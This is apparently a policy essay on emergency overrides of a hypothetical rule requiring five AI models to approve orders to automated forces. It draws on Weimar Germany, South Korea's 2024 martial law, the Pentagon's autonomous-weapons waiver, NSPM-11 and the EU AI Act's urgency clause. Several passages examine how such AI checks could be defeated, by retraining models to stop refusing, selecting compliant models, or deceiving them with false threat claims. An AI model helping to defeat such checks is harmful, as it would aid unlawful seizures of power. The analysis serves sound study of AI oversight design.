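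Judges may settle the question, as the Russian central bank has asked the EU's General Court to annul the regulation, partly because it believes the Council had to act unanimously (O'Kane, 2026, *Russian Central Bank begins EU Court challenge to regulation freezing its assets*). In October 2026 the court allowed 12 member states, the Commission and the foreign policy chief to take part in the case, the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ reported in *Суд ЕС расширил число сторон в деле о заморозке активов ЦБ России* (2026). While it is in force, the regulation bars anyone in the EU from enforcing a ruling that the Russian side has won over the freeze, although the bank can still ask a court to review whether a refusal to pay was lawful.

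The Council stretched its emergency power, but nobody seized control of that power. Twenty-five governments supported the freeze, which covers one foreign institution's assets, and the EU could still give them back. The need for broad support also stopped a more drastic step. *Article 122 TFEU* (Kreilinger, 2025) reports that the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, suggested within days that Article 122 could also authorise a loan to Ukraine based on the frozen assets. Belgium and others objected, and EU leaders agreed to borrow €90 billion against the EU's own budget instead.

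Repeated use is the bigger worry here. Just Security's *The EU Discovers Emergency Powers* counts 22 uses of Article 122 since 2009, 17 of them after 2020. Kreilinger counts only 13, perhaps because he leaves out extensions and amendments, but finds a similar increase. The European Parliament has no vote under this article and has gone to court over its use for defence loans. Belgium, Bulgaria, Italy and Malta voted for the freeze on the stated condition that it set no precedent for foreign policy, but their statement doesn't bind a future majority.

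### How often democracies decline under an emergency

About nine in ten national constitutions provide for emergency powers. At least 137 countries declared an emergency between 1985 and 2016, and 99 governments did so in the spring of 2020 alone. Most of these declarations did not end a democracy, so a few famous cases can't show how dangerous emergency powers usually are.

Lührmann and Rooney (2019), in *When Democracy has a Fever*, compared 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that democracy was 59% more likely to erode during a state of emergency. As they explain in their summary for Good Authority, *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019), they measured erosion with data from V-Dem, a project that collects the judgements of more than 3,000 country experts. They used those judgements to identify 54 cases of substantial erosion or breakdown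 over about 40 years. The comparison accounted for other influences, including economic development and inequality.

A later version of the study, *Autocratization by Decree*, raised the figure to 75%. Both versions cover 60 democracies over the same years, so the increase probably comes from a different statistical model or a different coding of the data, not a larger sample. Both found an effect in the same direction, but a change that large suggests that neither figure is precise.

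Both are relative increases. If 2% of democracies without an emergency began to erode in a given year, a 59% increase would mean that 3.2% of those in an emergency did, and a 75% increase would mean 3.5%. Most democracies in an emergency would still not begin to erode that year.

Good Authority also reports that 86% of the declines that coincided with an emergency ended in the collapse of democracy. It gives no matching figure for declines without an emergency, so it is hard to tell how much the emergencies contributed to the collapses.

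### Whether emergencies cause the decline

The same riots or insurgency could lead a government to declare an emergency and also weaken democracy directly. A leader who already intends to dismantle democracy has more reason to declare an emergency, and statistical controls for wealth and inequality can't account for that intention. Lührmann and Rooney accepted this in the first version of their paper, which described emergencies as a potential symptom of a sick democracy that may also speed up its decline.

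In a later study, *The abuse of emergency provisions*, Peltz examined consolidated democracies from 1973 to 2018. Emergencies declared over domestic events that people had caused were associated with democratic decline, while those declared after natural disasters were not. If emergency powers alone were enough to damage a democracy, emergencies declared after floods and earthquakes should have led to some decline too. The result suggests that much depends on the conflict behind the declaration or on what the leader wants. The powers themselves may still contribute to decline, because an emergency over a flood may be shorter and give a leader fewer excuses to arrest opponents.

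*States of Emergency after Domestic Turmoil* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) also treats the triggers of emergency declarations and their effects on civil and political rights as separate questions.

In the invented state, the hard cases for an override would be riots, strikes and disputed elections, the kind of emergency that Peltz links to decline. He doesn't make that link for emergencies like a flood, when the state might send drones to a town.

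Natural disasters can also be used to compare constitutions, because governments don't choose when they happen. Data for up to 122 countries from 1990 to 2011 cover 1,511 country-years with at least one sizeable disaster. An index scores each constitution on how easily the executive can declare an emergency and on the benefits it then gains, such as powers to dissolve parliament, suspend rights, take property and censor the press. The comparison adjusts for how many people each disaster affected.

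Basic rights suffered more where an emergency was easier to declare, especially after severe disasters. More people died where declaring an emergency gave the executive more benefits, and the power to suspend rights accounted for most of that result. Deaths had no clear overall relation to how easy it was to declare an emergency, although after earthquakes and floods more people died where it was easy.

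These results are evidence against the claim that an executive saves lives when it has fewer constraints. They are weaker evidence that emergency powers kill people. A harmful power should do more harm when used, yet the pattern was much the same whether or not the government had declared an emergency. Governments that write themselves generous powers may instead be worse at disaster relief. But the estimates for actual declarations were less precise, so a real difference could have gone unnoticed.

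In this comparison, respect for rights fell after disasters, while Peltz found no decline in democracy. Both findings can be right, because the disaster data include dictatorships and a government can mistreat people after a flood without changing how the country chooses its leaders.

The Israel Democracy Institute's *Summary* compares how leaders in South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey have used emergency powers. The institute chose countries where democracy had already declined, so the comparison can't show how often emergencies end badly. Turkey's government declared an emergency after a failed coup in 2016, and over the next two years it purged the courts and the civil service and changed the constitution. Good Authority reports that the government jailed more than 40,000 people and dismissed more than 140,000. The emergency began with a real attack, which made the later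 measures easier to defend.

Hungary's government accused the Council of calling an indefinite measure temporary, but it had long governed that way at home. Hungary has been under overlapping states of emergency since 2015, first over migration, then the pandemic, then the war in Ukraine. The institute found that the emergency powers were often unrelated to the crisis.

Courts and opposition parties seem to help prevent abuse of emergency powers. Peltz found abuse less likely where the highest court was independent and the opposition could investigate the government. But a leader can weaken those checks first. During India's emergency in the 1970s, Indira Gandhi's government amended the constitution to limit the courts' power to review emergency declarations. India later reversed the amendment.

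### Two parliaments that could end an emergency

The constitutions of Weimar Germany and South Korea both let the president declare an emergency and let parliament end it, but they differed in one way that mattered a great deal.

| | Weimar Germany (constitution of 1919) | South Korea (constitution of 1987) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can start the emergency | The president, with a minister's signature | The president, after the Cabinet deliberates |
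| What the president gains | Rule by decree, use of the army, power to suspend seven basic rights | Martial law, with special powers over the press, assembly, government and courts |
| How parliament can end it | By a majority vote | By a majority of all members, or 151 of 300 |
| Whether the president can dissolve parliament | Yes | No |

Friedrich Ebert, Germany's first president, used the emergency powers in Article 48 more than 100 times between 1919 and 1925, often to defend the republic. After Hitler's attempted coup in Munich in 1923, Ebert gave emergency authority to the head of the army, who returned it a few months later.

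His successor, Paul von Hindenburg, turned the clause into a way of governing without parliament. In July 1930 the Reichstag rejected part of the government's budget, and Hindenburg imposed the rejected measures by decree. The Reichstag voted on 18 July to revoke the decree. Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag the same day and issued a new version of the decree before the next election, while no parliament was sitting to revoke it. The Nazis went from 12 seats to 107 in that election.

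After that the Social Democrats tolerated the decrees, partly because another election might have strengthened the Nazis further. In 1932 the Reichstag passed five laws, while the president issued about 60 emergency decrees. In September 1932 the deputies again voted to revoke a decree, by 512 to 42. The chancellor, Franz von Papen, had already placed an order dissolving the Reichstag on the table, and the government treated the vote as void.

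Hindenburg and Papen had also used Article 48 in July 1932 to remove the elected government of Prussia, which controlled the largest police force in the country. Prussia's ministers sued, and in October the court ruled partly in their favour but left the police under the national government's control. When Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, his ally Hermann Göring took over that police force.

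On 28 February 1933, the day after a fire in the Reichstag building, Hindenburg signed a decree that suspended basic rights until further notice. He had dissolved parliament four weeks earlier, so once again there was no parliament to revoke the decree. It stayed in force until 1945. Göring's police arrested thousands of Communists under it. The new Reichstag met in March with the Communist deputies in prison or in hiding, and gave Hitler's government the power to make laws by itself.

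The collapse had other causes besides Article 48. The Depression had made governing much harder, and after July 1932 the Nazis and Communists together held a majority that could block a government but would never form one. Some way around the deadlock was probably unavoidable, but the president could use this one to remove the body that was supposed to supervise its use.

South Korea's constitution closes that gap, but President Yoon Suk Yeol tried to get around this protection by force. He declared martial law at about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, an order banning political activity followed, and the troops sent to the National Assembly had instructions to suspend its work. About two and a half hours after the declaration, all 190 members present voted to end martial law. Yoon complied at about 4:30 a.m.

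### What the troops did in Seoul

The institute credits large crowds, parliamentary staff and some hesitation in the security forces. South Korea's Constitutional Court reached a similar view when it removed Yoon from office in April 2025. It found that the Assembly could vote so quickly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders passively.

Colonel Kim Moon-sang, who handled operations at the command that defends the capital, testified that he had repeatedly refused to let helicopters carrying special forces enter the restricted airspace over Seoul because nobody would explain their mission. His refusals delayed them by about 40 minutes, more than a quarter of the time between the declaration and the vote. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, from the same command, testified that he had been ordered to bring lawmakers out of the Assembly building, and that he told reinforcements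 not to cross a bridge on the way there.

These officers had an interest in appearing reluctant once martial law had failed. Other troops broke windows and entered the building, where staff held them back with furniture and fire extinguishers. But the helicopters did arrive late, and armed soldiers never reached the chamber despite facing little physical resistance, which is hard to explain if every unit was trying its best.

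Courts have since given long prison terms to five commanders who went along with the plan, and in February 2026 a Seoul court convicted Yoon of leading an insurrection and sentenced him to life in prison. These sentences came too late to influence anyone in December 2024, but earlier ones might have, since South Korean courts had convicted the former presidents Chun Doo-hwan and Roh Tae-woo in 1996 for their part in the military takeover of 1979 and 1980.

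That takeover also shows what can happen when troops obey. In May 1980 the military extended martial law to the whole country. Members of the Assembly wanted to vote to end it when they met a few days later, but soldiers kept them out of the building. In the city of Gwangju, troops killed well over 100 civilians. Human soldiers are therefore an unreliable check, and anyone planning to replace them with models shouldn't assume that the soldiers would always have refused.

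### If the forces in Seoul had been automated

Ending martial law in 2024 required 151 votes, and 190 members were present. If the forces had kept out 40 more, the vote would have failed. Many of those who got in had climbed fences or slipped past police.

Suppose Yoon had commanded drones and ground robots that obeyed him, and no concurrence rule had applied. Machines already stationed in Seoul could have surrounded the Assembly within minutes. Nobody would have held up a helicopter or stopped reinforcements at a bridge, and a fence with a robot every few metres would have been very hard to climb. The crowds might still have come, but they would have faced machines without the soldiers' reluctance to use force. As in 1980, the members probably wouldn't have reached the chamber in time.

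Under the invented state's rule, with no override, Yoon would have needed all five models to approve the order. Martial law in South Korea doesn't give the president power to close the Assembly, so the models should have refused, and one honest model would have been enough to stop the deployment. This would have been a better safeguard than relying on soldiers to refuse, since some of them did enter the building. The rule could still have failed if Yoon had said the troops were protecting the building from a North Korean attack and all five models had believed him. He did justify martial law as a defence against pro-North Korean forces.

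If a declaration of martial law had triggered an override, Yoon could have cancelled that protection with a televised speech, and the models' refusals would no longer have mattered. The Assembly would still have had the legal right to end martial law, but the machines would have kept its members outside. Hindenburg prevented a vote by using his legal power to dissolve parliament, but a president with automated forces could prevent one without that power.

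A successful vote might not have been enough either. Soldiers began to leave the Assembly soon after the members voted, more than three hours before Yoon formally lifted martial law. They could hear the news and decide that the plan had failed. Robots that accept orders only from the holder of the override would stay until the holder recalled them. For parliament's vote to have the same effect on robots, they would have to treat it as an order to stop and receive it through a channel that the president couldn't cut off.

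## Waivers and urgency clauses in present rules on military and police AI

Some existing rules on military and police AI require approval but allow exceptions, though no government appears to have a law on machines keeping lawmakers out of their own building. In the United States, three senior officials must agree before the military develops certain autonomous weapons, but one official can waive that requirement. In the European Union, police need permission from a court or an independent authority before they use live face recognition, but can start without it in urgent cases. People, not AI models, give these approvals, and the American ones apply to a type of weapon rather than to each order to use it.

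### The directive on autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets by themselves. Such a weapon needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development begins. It needs approval again before the military fields it, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. Each time, the officials must verify seven points, including that commanders can exercise appropriate human judgement and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon.

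A one-sentence clause lets any of those four officials ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the requirements in cases of "urgent military need".

The directive doesn't define what triggers a waiver or distinguish between reviewers who haven't answered yet and reviewers who have refused. If the under secretary for policy rejects a weapon, the under secretary for research can ask the deputy secretary to waive the review.

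Only the deputy can grant a waiver, and one of the four reviewers has to request it. Suppose each official, including the deputy, has an independent one-in-ten chance of backing a weapon that ought to fail. The weapon would pass both reviews only if all four reviewers backed it, which would happen in 1 of 10,000 cases. It would get a waiver if at least one reviewer asked and the deputy agreed, which would happen in about 340 of 10,000. Officials who serve the same president don't judge independently, so the real gap is probably smaller, but a waiver is still much easier to get than approval in both reviews.

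The deputy secretary can waive the senior reviews and the checks that are part of them, but not the directive's separate rules on testing or the military services' own duty to get a legal review. After a waiver, though, no senior official has to verify that anyone followed those rules.

The waiver could also apply to removing a concurrence rule. An approved weapon needs new reviews if its algorithms, missions or targets change substantially. If a military had built the rule into its drones' software, removing the rule might count as such a change, and the deputy could waive the review.

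The directive sets no time limit on a waiver and doesn't require any record of one. Congress has since added a reporting duty.

The directive exempts two kinds of weapons from senior review, provided that an operator supervises them and they target objects, not people. The first kind defends bases or crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks. The second defends deployed drones and robotic vessels, and this class will grow as the military buys more of both. The Pentagon has to document why a weapon qualifies, but it doesn't need the senior officials' agreement.

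These exemptions already deal with emergencies that last seconds. The waiver is for cases where the military wants a new weapon within weeks or months. Three officials could sign a form in a day, so a waiver must save time mostly by skipping the checks done before signing, and those checks provide most of the protection.

### What outsiders know about waivers

No waiver under the directive seems to be public. That is weak evidence that the deputy has never granted one, because the Pentagon refuses to discuss reviews of particular weapons, as DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) describes. A spokesperson did say in March 2019, more than six years after the directive was issued, that no weapon had yet been required to go through senior review. If so, the exemptions and definitions had kept every weapon out of senior review, and none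 had needed a waiver.

Congress has since required annual reports on lethal autonomous weapons to its defence committees until the end of 2029 (*FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066*, reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI legislation). Each report must list the weapons that officials have approved or refused, those still under review, and those that received a waiver. The first was due by 31 December 2025.

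The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 added a faster notice requirement, now section 130g of title 10 of the US Code. The secretary of defense must tell the same committees about any waiver within 30 days, as AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061* sets out. The notice must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and state how long it is likely to last. It must be unclassified, but the secretary can put details in a classified annex.

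This means someone outside the Pentagon has a record of the waiver. It doesn't cover exempt weapons or set a time limit, since the secretary could report an anticipated duration of ten years. 30 days is also a long time compared with a coup, so the notice could do little to stop one already under way.

The notice also depends on a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite. Section 130g covers any successor to Directive 3000.09, but if a new version required no senior review, there would be nothing to waive and therefore nothing to report. The secretary would still have to tell Congress about the new version. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), an earlier law requires the secretary to notify the committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and to explain it.

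### The waiver's holder also has drones to deliver

In June 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth put most of the Pentagon's drone programmes under one manager, who reports to the deputy secretary. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026) also created a steering board, which the deputy secretary chairs. Its members include the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the under secretaries for research and for acquisition.

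The official who can waive the reviews also oversees the effort to field drones quickly, and three of the four reviewing offices have seats on the board with him. The under secretary for policy isn't listed as a member but must coordinate all policy on unmanned systems with the new manager. The memo's message to the whole department is that "speed of execution is paramount". A deputy who is responsible for delivering drones is likely to see urgent need more readily than one who isn't, though there are good reasons to put one person in charge of a slow and scattered programme. However, the manager can also halt the fielding of a system.

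Hegseth has also discouraged officials from refusing requests for anti-drone equipment. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* that a September memo told officials who review these requests to treat delay as an operational risk. In November, Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force that leads counter-drone work, according to Vincent (2026) in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

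These memos cover defences against drones, where slow approvals can lead to deaths. But the method could easily spread, and it counts only one kind of mistake. If a state recorded every refusal by its models as a risk but kept no matching record of bad approvals, it would steadily accumulate reasons to use the override.

Command over drones may also become more concentrated. The Pentagon wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command, a single headquarters under a four-star officer, to begin operating by 1 October 2027. Congress must authorise a new command of this kind. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, according to the planners' memo, the secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress doesn't pass the legislation. Forethought suggested splitting autonomous weapons among many officers, and this plan seems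 to do the opposite, although nobody has said how much force the new commander will control directly.

### The June 2026 memorandum

President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* on 5 June 2026 to speed up the use of AI in the military and the intelligence agencies. Four of its orders are relevant to a concurrence rule.

- Agencies had 120 days to change their purchasing so that they can quickly adopt the most advanced models from several vendors.
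- Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system that US personnel depend on, or disable or degrade it.
- Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. The head of an agency can make exceptions where national security requires them, for up to a year each.
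- The secretary had 90 days to revise Directive 3000.09, and must review it every year after that.

The contract exception, which lets an official keep an uncooperative supplier, is stricter than the waiver for fielding an unreviewed weapon. It must end within a year, and the head of the agency must report it in writing to two presidential assistants within 30 days. The weapons waiver has no firm time limit, but reports about it go to Congress, while those about contracts stay within the White House.

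The deadline for revising the directive was 3 September 2026. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending, and no new version appears to have come out by early December. The 2023 waiver is still in force unless the Pentagon has issued a new version without publishing it. Nobody outside the Pentagon can tell whether the revision will tighten the waiver.

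People who know the directive disagree about how much to worry. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version at the Pentagon, told NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that he isn't very concerned, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, fears that the department will act before thinking through the consequences and has asked Hegseth what is going into the revision. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the directive should also treat the software that picks targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system. If the Pentagon accepted that argument, a panel of models that approves orders might need senior review, which the deputy could waive.

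### What a ban on vendor control means for a veto

The memorandum doesn't mention any rule requiring models to agree, but its ban on vendor control would be a serious obstacle to one. Under unanimity, each of the invented state's five developers could block any order by training its model to refuse or by switching it off, and the memorandum appears to forbid that capability.

A four-of-five rule fits the ban better, because two companies would have to withhold approval to stop an order. A lawyer could argue that such a rule complies, but a government that worries about one company's veto would probably also worry about two companies acting together.

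The ban's wording leaves another opening, because it is unclear how much of the ban is qualified by the phrase "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". The phrase comes straight after the words about materially modifying a system. If it applies to everything before it, the government is allowed to knowingly give a vendor's model a veto, but not if the phrase applies only to modifying a system.

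The government could also run the models on its own computers, cut off the developers' access and test what each model refuses before accepting it. A refusal would then come from software the government runs, and the developer couldn't change the model's behaviour during a crisis. The memorandum seems to allow this, since it lets agencies customise commercial AI or build their own.

But this moves the danger from the vendors to the executive. The memorandum calls for steerability, which it defines as the ability to shape systems' internal behaviour towards given objectives. A president whose engineers can retrain all five models can have those models trained not to refuse. If one team maintains all five, a plotter needs only that team's help, and the chance of corrupting the whole panel could rise from the earlier figure of one in 100,000 to nearer one in ten.

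The memorandum's ban applies to companies and adversaries, not to courts or legislatures, so it doesn't rule out a law that places each model in the custody of a different public body. The memorandum is also only a presidential instruction, so Congress could override it by statute and a later president could withdraw it.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic is the closest thing to a real test of a vendor's veto. Anthropic was willing to adapt its terms for military customers but refused to allow its Claude models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted unrestricted access. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that such weapons may prove critical to national defence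 but argued that today's AI isn't reliable enough to run them. The Pentagon isn't publicly known to use Claude, or any other leading model, in autonomous weapons.

The government responded by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that allows it to exclude a supplier. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, however, a federal court in California had found a parallel designation under another law to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to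 rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). In mid-November the appeals ruling still stood.

The government has a reasonable case. Voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive, and Congress and the courts, not a supplier, are supposed to decide what the military may do. A commander who relies on a model in battle needs to know that it will work. If a company can change the model after delivery, the commander also has to trust everyone at the company who could make the change, and trust that none of them will be hacked or bribed.

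Anthropic also has a case, because it stated its limits openly and the government could have bought from another supplier without declaring the company a risk. A supplier has good reason not to sell its product for a use in which it thinks the product will fail. The court's reasoning could also apply to many other vendors, since any vendor that updates its models has some ability to influence them. The government might reply that a company that has already refused two uses is more likely than others to use that ability.

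The dispute was about contract terms. No model blocked an order, and the state had never asked Anthropic for a veto. If a legislature adopted a concurrence rule, the veto would come from the law rather than a company's policy. Even so, the case is good evidence that this administration would resist a veto shaped by a vendor, and that at least some judges would support it. One dispute can't show how other governments would behave.

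It could also affect what future models refuse. A developer that sees a rival lose military business has a reason to train its own model to refuse less, and the June memorandum tells agencies to drop companies that repeatedly resist its policies. If ten developers offered models and the government kept the five that raised the fewest objections, the panel would have fewer false vetoes. But because all five would have been selected for compliance, they would be more likely to approve the same unlawful order.

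### The Senate's provisions for fiscal 2027

Congress could put some limits on military AI into law, where a waiver in a Pentagon directive could not override them. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported in July that a Senate committee had approved such rules in its version of the annual defence bill for fiscal 2027.

According to NOTUS, the bill would bar the military from using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, or to track people or groups in the United States whose activities the Constitution protects. It would also bar the military from planning attacks with AI unless people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". It would make some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons law and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving such weapons to Congress. When NOTUS described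 the bill in June, it had not reached the Senate floor. It still had to pass the Senate, be reconciled with the House version and be signed by the president.

The deputy secretary can waive the senior reviews because the Pentagon created them. If Congress wrote a requirement into law, the deputy could waive it only if the law allowed that. An emergency waiver would therefore depend on whether the final text includes an exception for urgent need and how it defines that exception.

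The phrase about human judgement would require less than it seems to, because the bill doesn't define what level is appropriate. The same phrase is already in the directive, and an official US paper from 2018 called "appropriate" a flexible term with no fixed level that applies to every situation. The Congressional Research Service notes that US policy doesn't prohibit lethal autonomous weapons or require a person to control them manually. A Pentagon official nevertheless told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator has always been "in the loop". That is hard to reconcile with the directive, which defines autonomous weapons by their ability to attack without further action from an operator.

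*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group ARI, calls for a stronger rule that would set a legal minimum of human involvement in every decision to use lethal force. It presents this as necessary for military effectiveness. Such a law would put people back into the decision, which might restore some of the check that reluctant soldiers provide. But one person who approves whatever the leader orders would satisfy it, so it wouldn't replace a rule requiring several independent parties to agree.

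The Pentagon's view of responsibility could also make a software veto harder to introduce. The same official said that the operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for the lawful use of AI. On that view, a model can advise a commander but shouldn't be able to stop one. Under a concurrence rule, a commander could still be fully responsible for an order the models approved. But the rule would make their approval a condition of acting, and the present chain of command has no such condition.

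### The European clause for live face recognition

The EU's AI Act has a much tighter exception for urgent cases. Live biometric identification compares the faces or other features of people passing a camera with a database. Article 5 bans police from using it in public places except to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as kidnapping and trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. A member state must also pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions.

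Police normally need advance approval for each use from a court or from an independent authority whose decision is binding. In a "duly justified situation of urgency", they may start without approval but must request it without undue delay and within 24 hours. If approval is refused, they must stop at once and delete all the data and results.

The word "urgency" is as vague here as it is in the American directive. However, a waiver under Directive 3000.09 removes the review, while the European clause only postpones it. Police who start early gain a day or so. The authority then decides, as it would have in advance, whether the use was necessary and proportionate for one of the three purposes, and limited in time, place and the people it covered. A body outside the police makes the final decision, whereas the deputy secretary belongs to the department that wants the weapon.

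Article 5 gives police 24 hours to request authorisation but sets no deadline for the answer, so a slow authority could leave the cameras running for longer. The procedure also relies on the police to report themselves, although they must separately notify a market regulator and the data protection authority of each use.

Deleting the data doesn't undo all the effects of using it. Officers who have learned where somebody was last night will still know, and they may already have made an arrest. The Act limits that damage by forbidding any decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person if it is based only on the system's output.

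The same procedure, applied to automated forces, would let an official send drones first and ask the models or a court afterwards. That could work for the 20 unarmed drones sent to a flooded town, which can fly home if approval is refused. It would fail for an order to surround a parliament. Martial law in Seoul lasted about six hours, so Yoon could have waited until it was over to ask for approval and still met a 24-hour deadline.

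The European AI Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. A coup would probably begin in one of these areas. A government that wanted to use live face recognition against a crowd outside parliament would have an obvious reason to call the crowd a threat to national security.

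## Whether there should be an override at all

The American waiver and the European urgency clause both rest on the assumption that a rule requiring approval needs an exception for emergencies. Legal theorists have argued for a century about whether it does. Some want the exception written into the law, some want the law to allow none, and some doubt that law restrains a government in a crisis at all. They assumed that people would carry out the orders, so their arguments may not hold when software enforces the rule.

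### Whether a law can describe an emergency in advance

In *Political Theology* (1922, translated into English by Schwab), the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who later joined the Nazi Party, made the classic argument that nobody can anticipate the details of an extreme emergency or spell out what dealing with it will require. In his view, the most a constitution can do is name who may act. That person decides whether there is an emergency and what to do about it, and is therefore the real sovereign.

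Schmitt is surely right that no legislature can list every emergency, but a law can limit the response to an emergency without foreseeing it. A parliament that never imagined a particular flood can still forbid the army to shoot flood victims. A concurrence rule needs even less foresight, because the models evaluate each order when it arrives and can approve a lawful response to an emergency nobody foresaw.

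Schmitt's question about who decides is harder to avoid. In the invented state, the official with the override is Schmitt's sovereign. If the state abolishes the override, the final decision passes to the five models, or to whoever trains them.

Ackerman (2004), in *The Emergency Constitution*, wants emergency exceptions written in advance and kept narrow. He was writing after the attacks of 11 September 2001, mainly about detaining suspects. He argues that if respect for civil liberties paralyses a government, politicians will sacrifice those liberties and voters will applaud. He would let the executive act alone for a week or two at most, after which the emergency would lapse unless the legislature kept renewing it, by a larger majority each time. Many extreme measures would stay forbidden throughout.

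Ackerman's scheme would greatly improve on the invented state's one vague sentence, but its opening week is a problem. Police who detain suspects for a week leave the legislature free to meet and object, while automated forces could shut the legislature down within an hour. The scheme therefore protects the invented state only if orders against the legislature are among the measures forbidden from the start.

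In *The Constitution of Law*, Dyzenhaus finds another gap in Ackerman's emergency constitution. Ackerman gives judges a small role because they have usually deferred to governments in emergencies, yet he relies on the same judges to object if a government ignores the emergency constitution. Ackerman accepts that if attacks came often enough, no legal structure would prevent a disaster for civil liberties.

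### Whether legal limits hold in a crisis

In *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State*, Posner and Vermeule compare the American responses to the 2001 attacks and the 2008 financial crisis. A week after the attacks, Congress gave the president broad authority to use force, and in 2008 it gave the Treasury about $700 billion to spend with wide discretion. They argue that legislators and judges had no real choice, because the public wanted action, nobody knew what would happen next, and only the executive could move quickly.

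They had already criticised the "strict" view that constitutional rules should not relax in an emergency in *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003). Their later book, *The Executive Unbound*, went further. *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)* summarises the book as claiming that, in practice, neither the law nor Congress nor the courts meaningfully constrain the executive. Posner's own summary, in Lawfare's *The Executive Unbound, Pandemic Edition*, is milder and allows for some weak checks from Congress, the courts and the states.

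The milder version fits Posner and Vermeule's evidence better. Congress gave the president less than he asked for in 2001, and the House voted down the first bailout plan in 2008 even though markets were falling. The Supreme Court ruled against the president's detention policies in 2006 and 2008, though it didn't order anyone's release. Posner and Vermeule attribute the administration's more cautious behaviour in 2008 largely to its lost popularity and credibility.

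Losing popularity restrains a president who needs other people's help, but a president with obedient automated forces needs less help. If politics is the main restraint on leaders in a crisis, automation is more dangerous than it would be in a country where courts played that role.

Their argument about law also applies poorly to software. A court's ruling has no effect until somebody obeys it, and judges who expect defiance may prefer not to rule. If the drones need five approvals and get four, they stay on the ground without anyone having to enforce the decision. But a state could still make the models as deferential as those judges by training them to accept the executive's account of the facts in any emergency.

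Dyzenhaus thinks that the legislature, the government and the judges can and should cooperate to keep official action within the law during emergencies. He admits that the judges' record is "at worst dismal, at best ambiguous". One of his examples involves a 1963 South African law that let the police hold people for interrogation for up to 90 days. The country's highest court refused to order that a detainee, Albie Sachs, be allowed books and writing materials, because the law was meant to put psychological pressure on detainees. Dyzenhaus argues that the decision helped persuade the security forces that they could torture people with impunity.

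Dyzenhaus calls a situation in which law places no limits on officials a "black hole". In a "grey hole" there are limits, but they are so weak that officials can do more or less as they please. He thinks grey holes do more harm, because they make lawless action look lawful.

An override that suspends all five models removes their check on the use of force, and everybody can see that it does. If engineers instead retrained the models to approve whatever the government ordered during an emergency, every order would arrive with five approvals and a complete record, as if the models had checked it. An openly declared override would be less misleading.

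Dyzenhaus also distinguishes the rule of law from rule by law, under which any statute is enough to give government action a legal basis. Suppose a legislature full of loyalists authorises the president to order the courts closed. A model that checked only whether the order had a basis in statute would approve it. The models would therefore also have to test orders against the constitution, including its protections for courts and elections.

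*Our Schmittian Administrative Law* (2009) argues instead that black and grey holes are built into American administrative law and that hoping to remove them all is utopian. That may be true of a legal system with hundreds of agencies, but a concurrence rule covers one kind of act, so closing its gaps is a much smaller job.

### Letting officials break the rule openly

In *Chaos and Rules*, Gross (2003) argues against writing any emergency exception into the law. Under his proposal, officials may break the law if they believe a catastrophe requires it, but they must publicly disclose that they did. The public or its representatives then decide whether to punish the official or ratify the act, for example by passing an indemnity law, granting a pardon or re-electing the official. Officials can't be sure of ratification, so Gross expects them to break the law only when the stakes are very high.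 He also expects emergency powers to spread less easily into ordinary times if they were never legal.

Gross's best example is George Little, an American naval captain who seized a Danish ship during a conflict with France. He was following instructions from the executive that went further than Congress had allowed. In 1804 the Supreme Court held him liable for damages. Congress later repaid him, but he couldn't have counted on that when he acted.

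Dyzenhaus replies that officials will correctly come to expect an indemnity. Some of Gross's own evidence supports Dyzenhaus. Gross notes that when federal officials are personally liable for violating constitutional rights, the government now pays almost automatically. Ackerman worries that officials who treat lawlessness as a virtue may stir up fear to prolong it.

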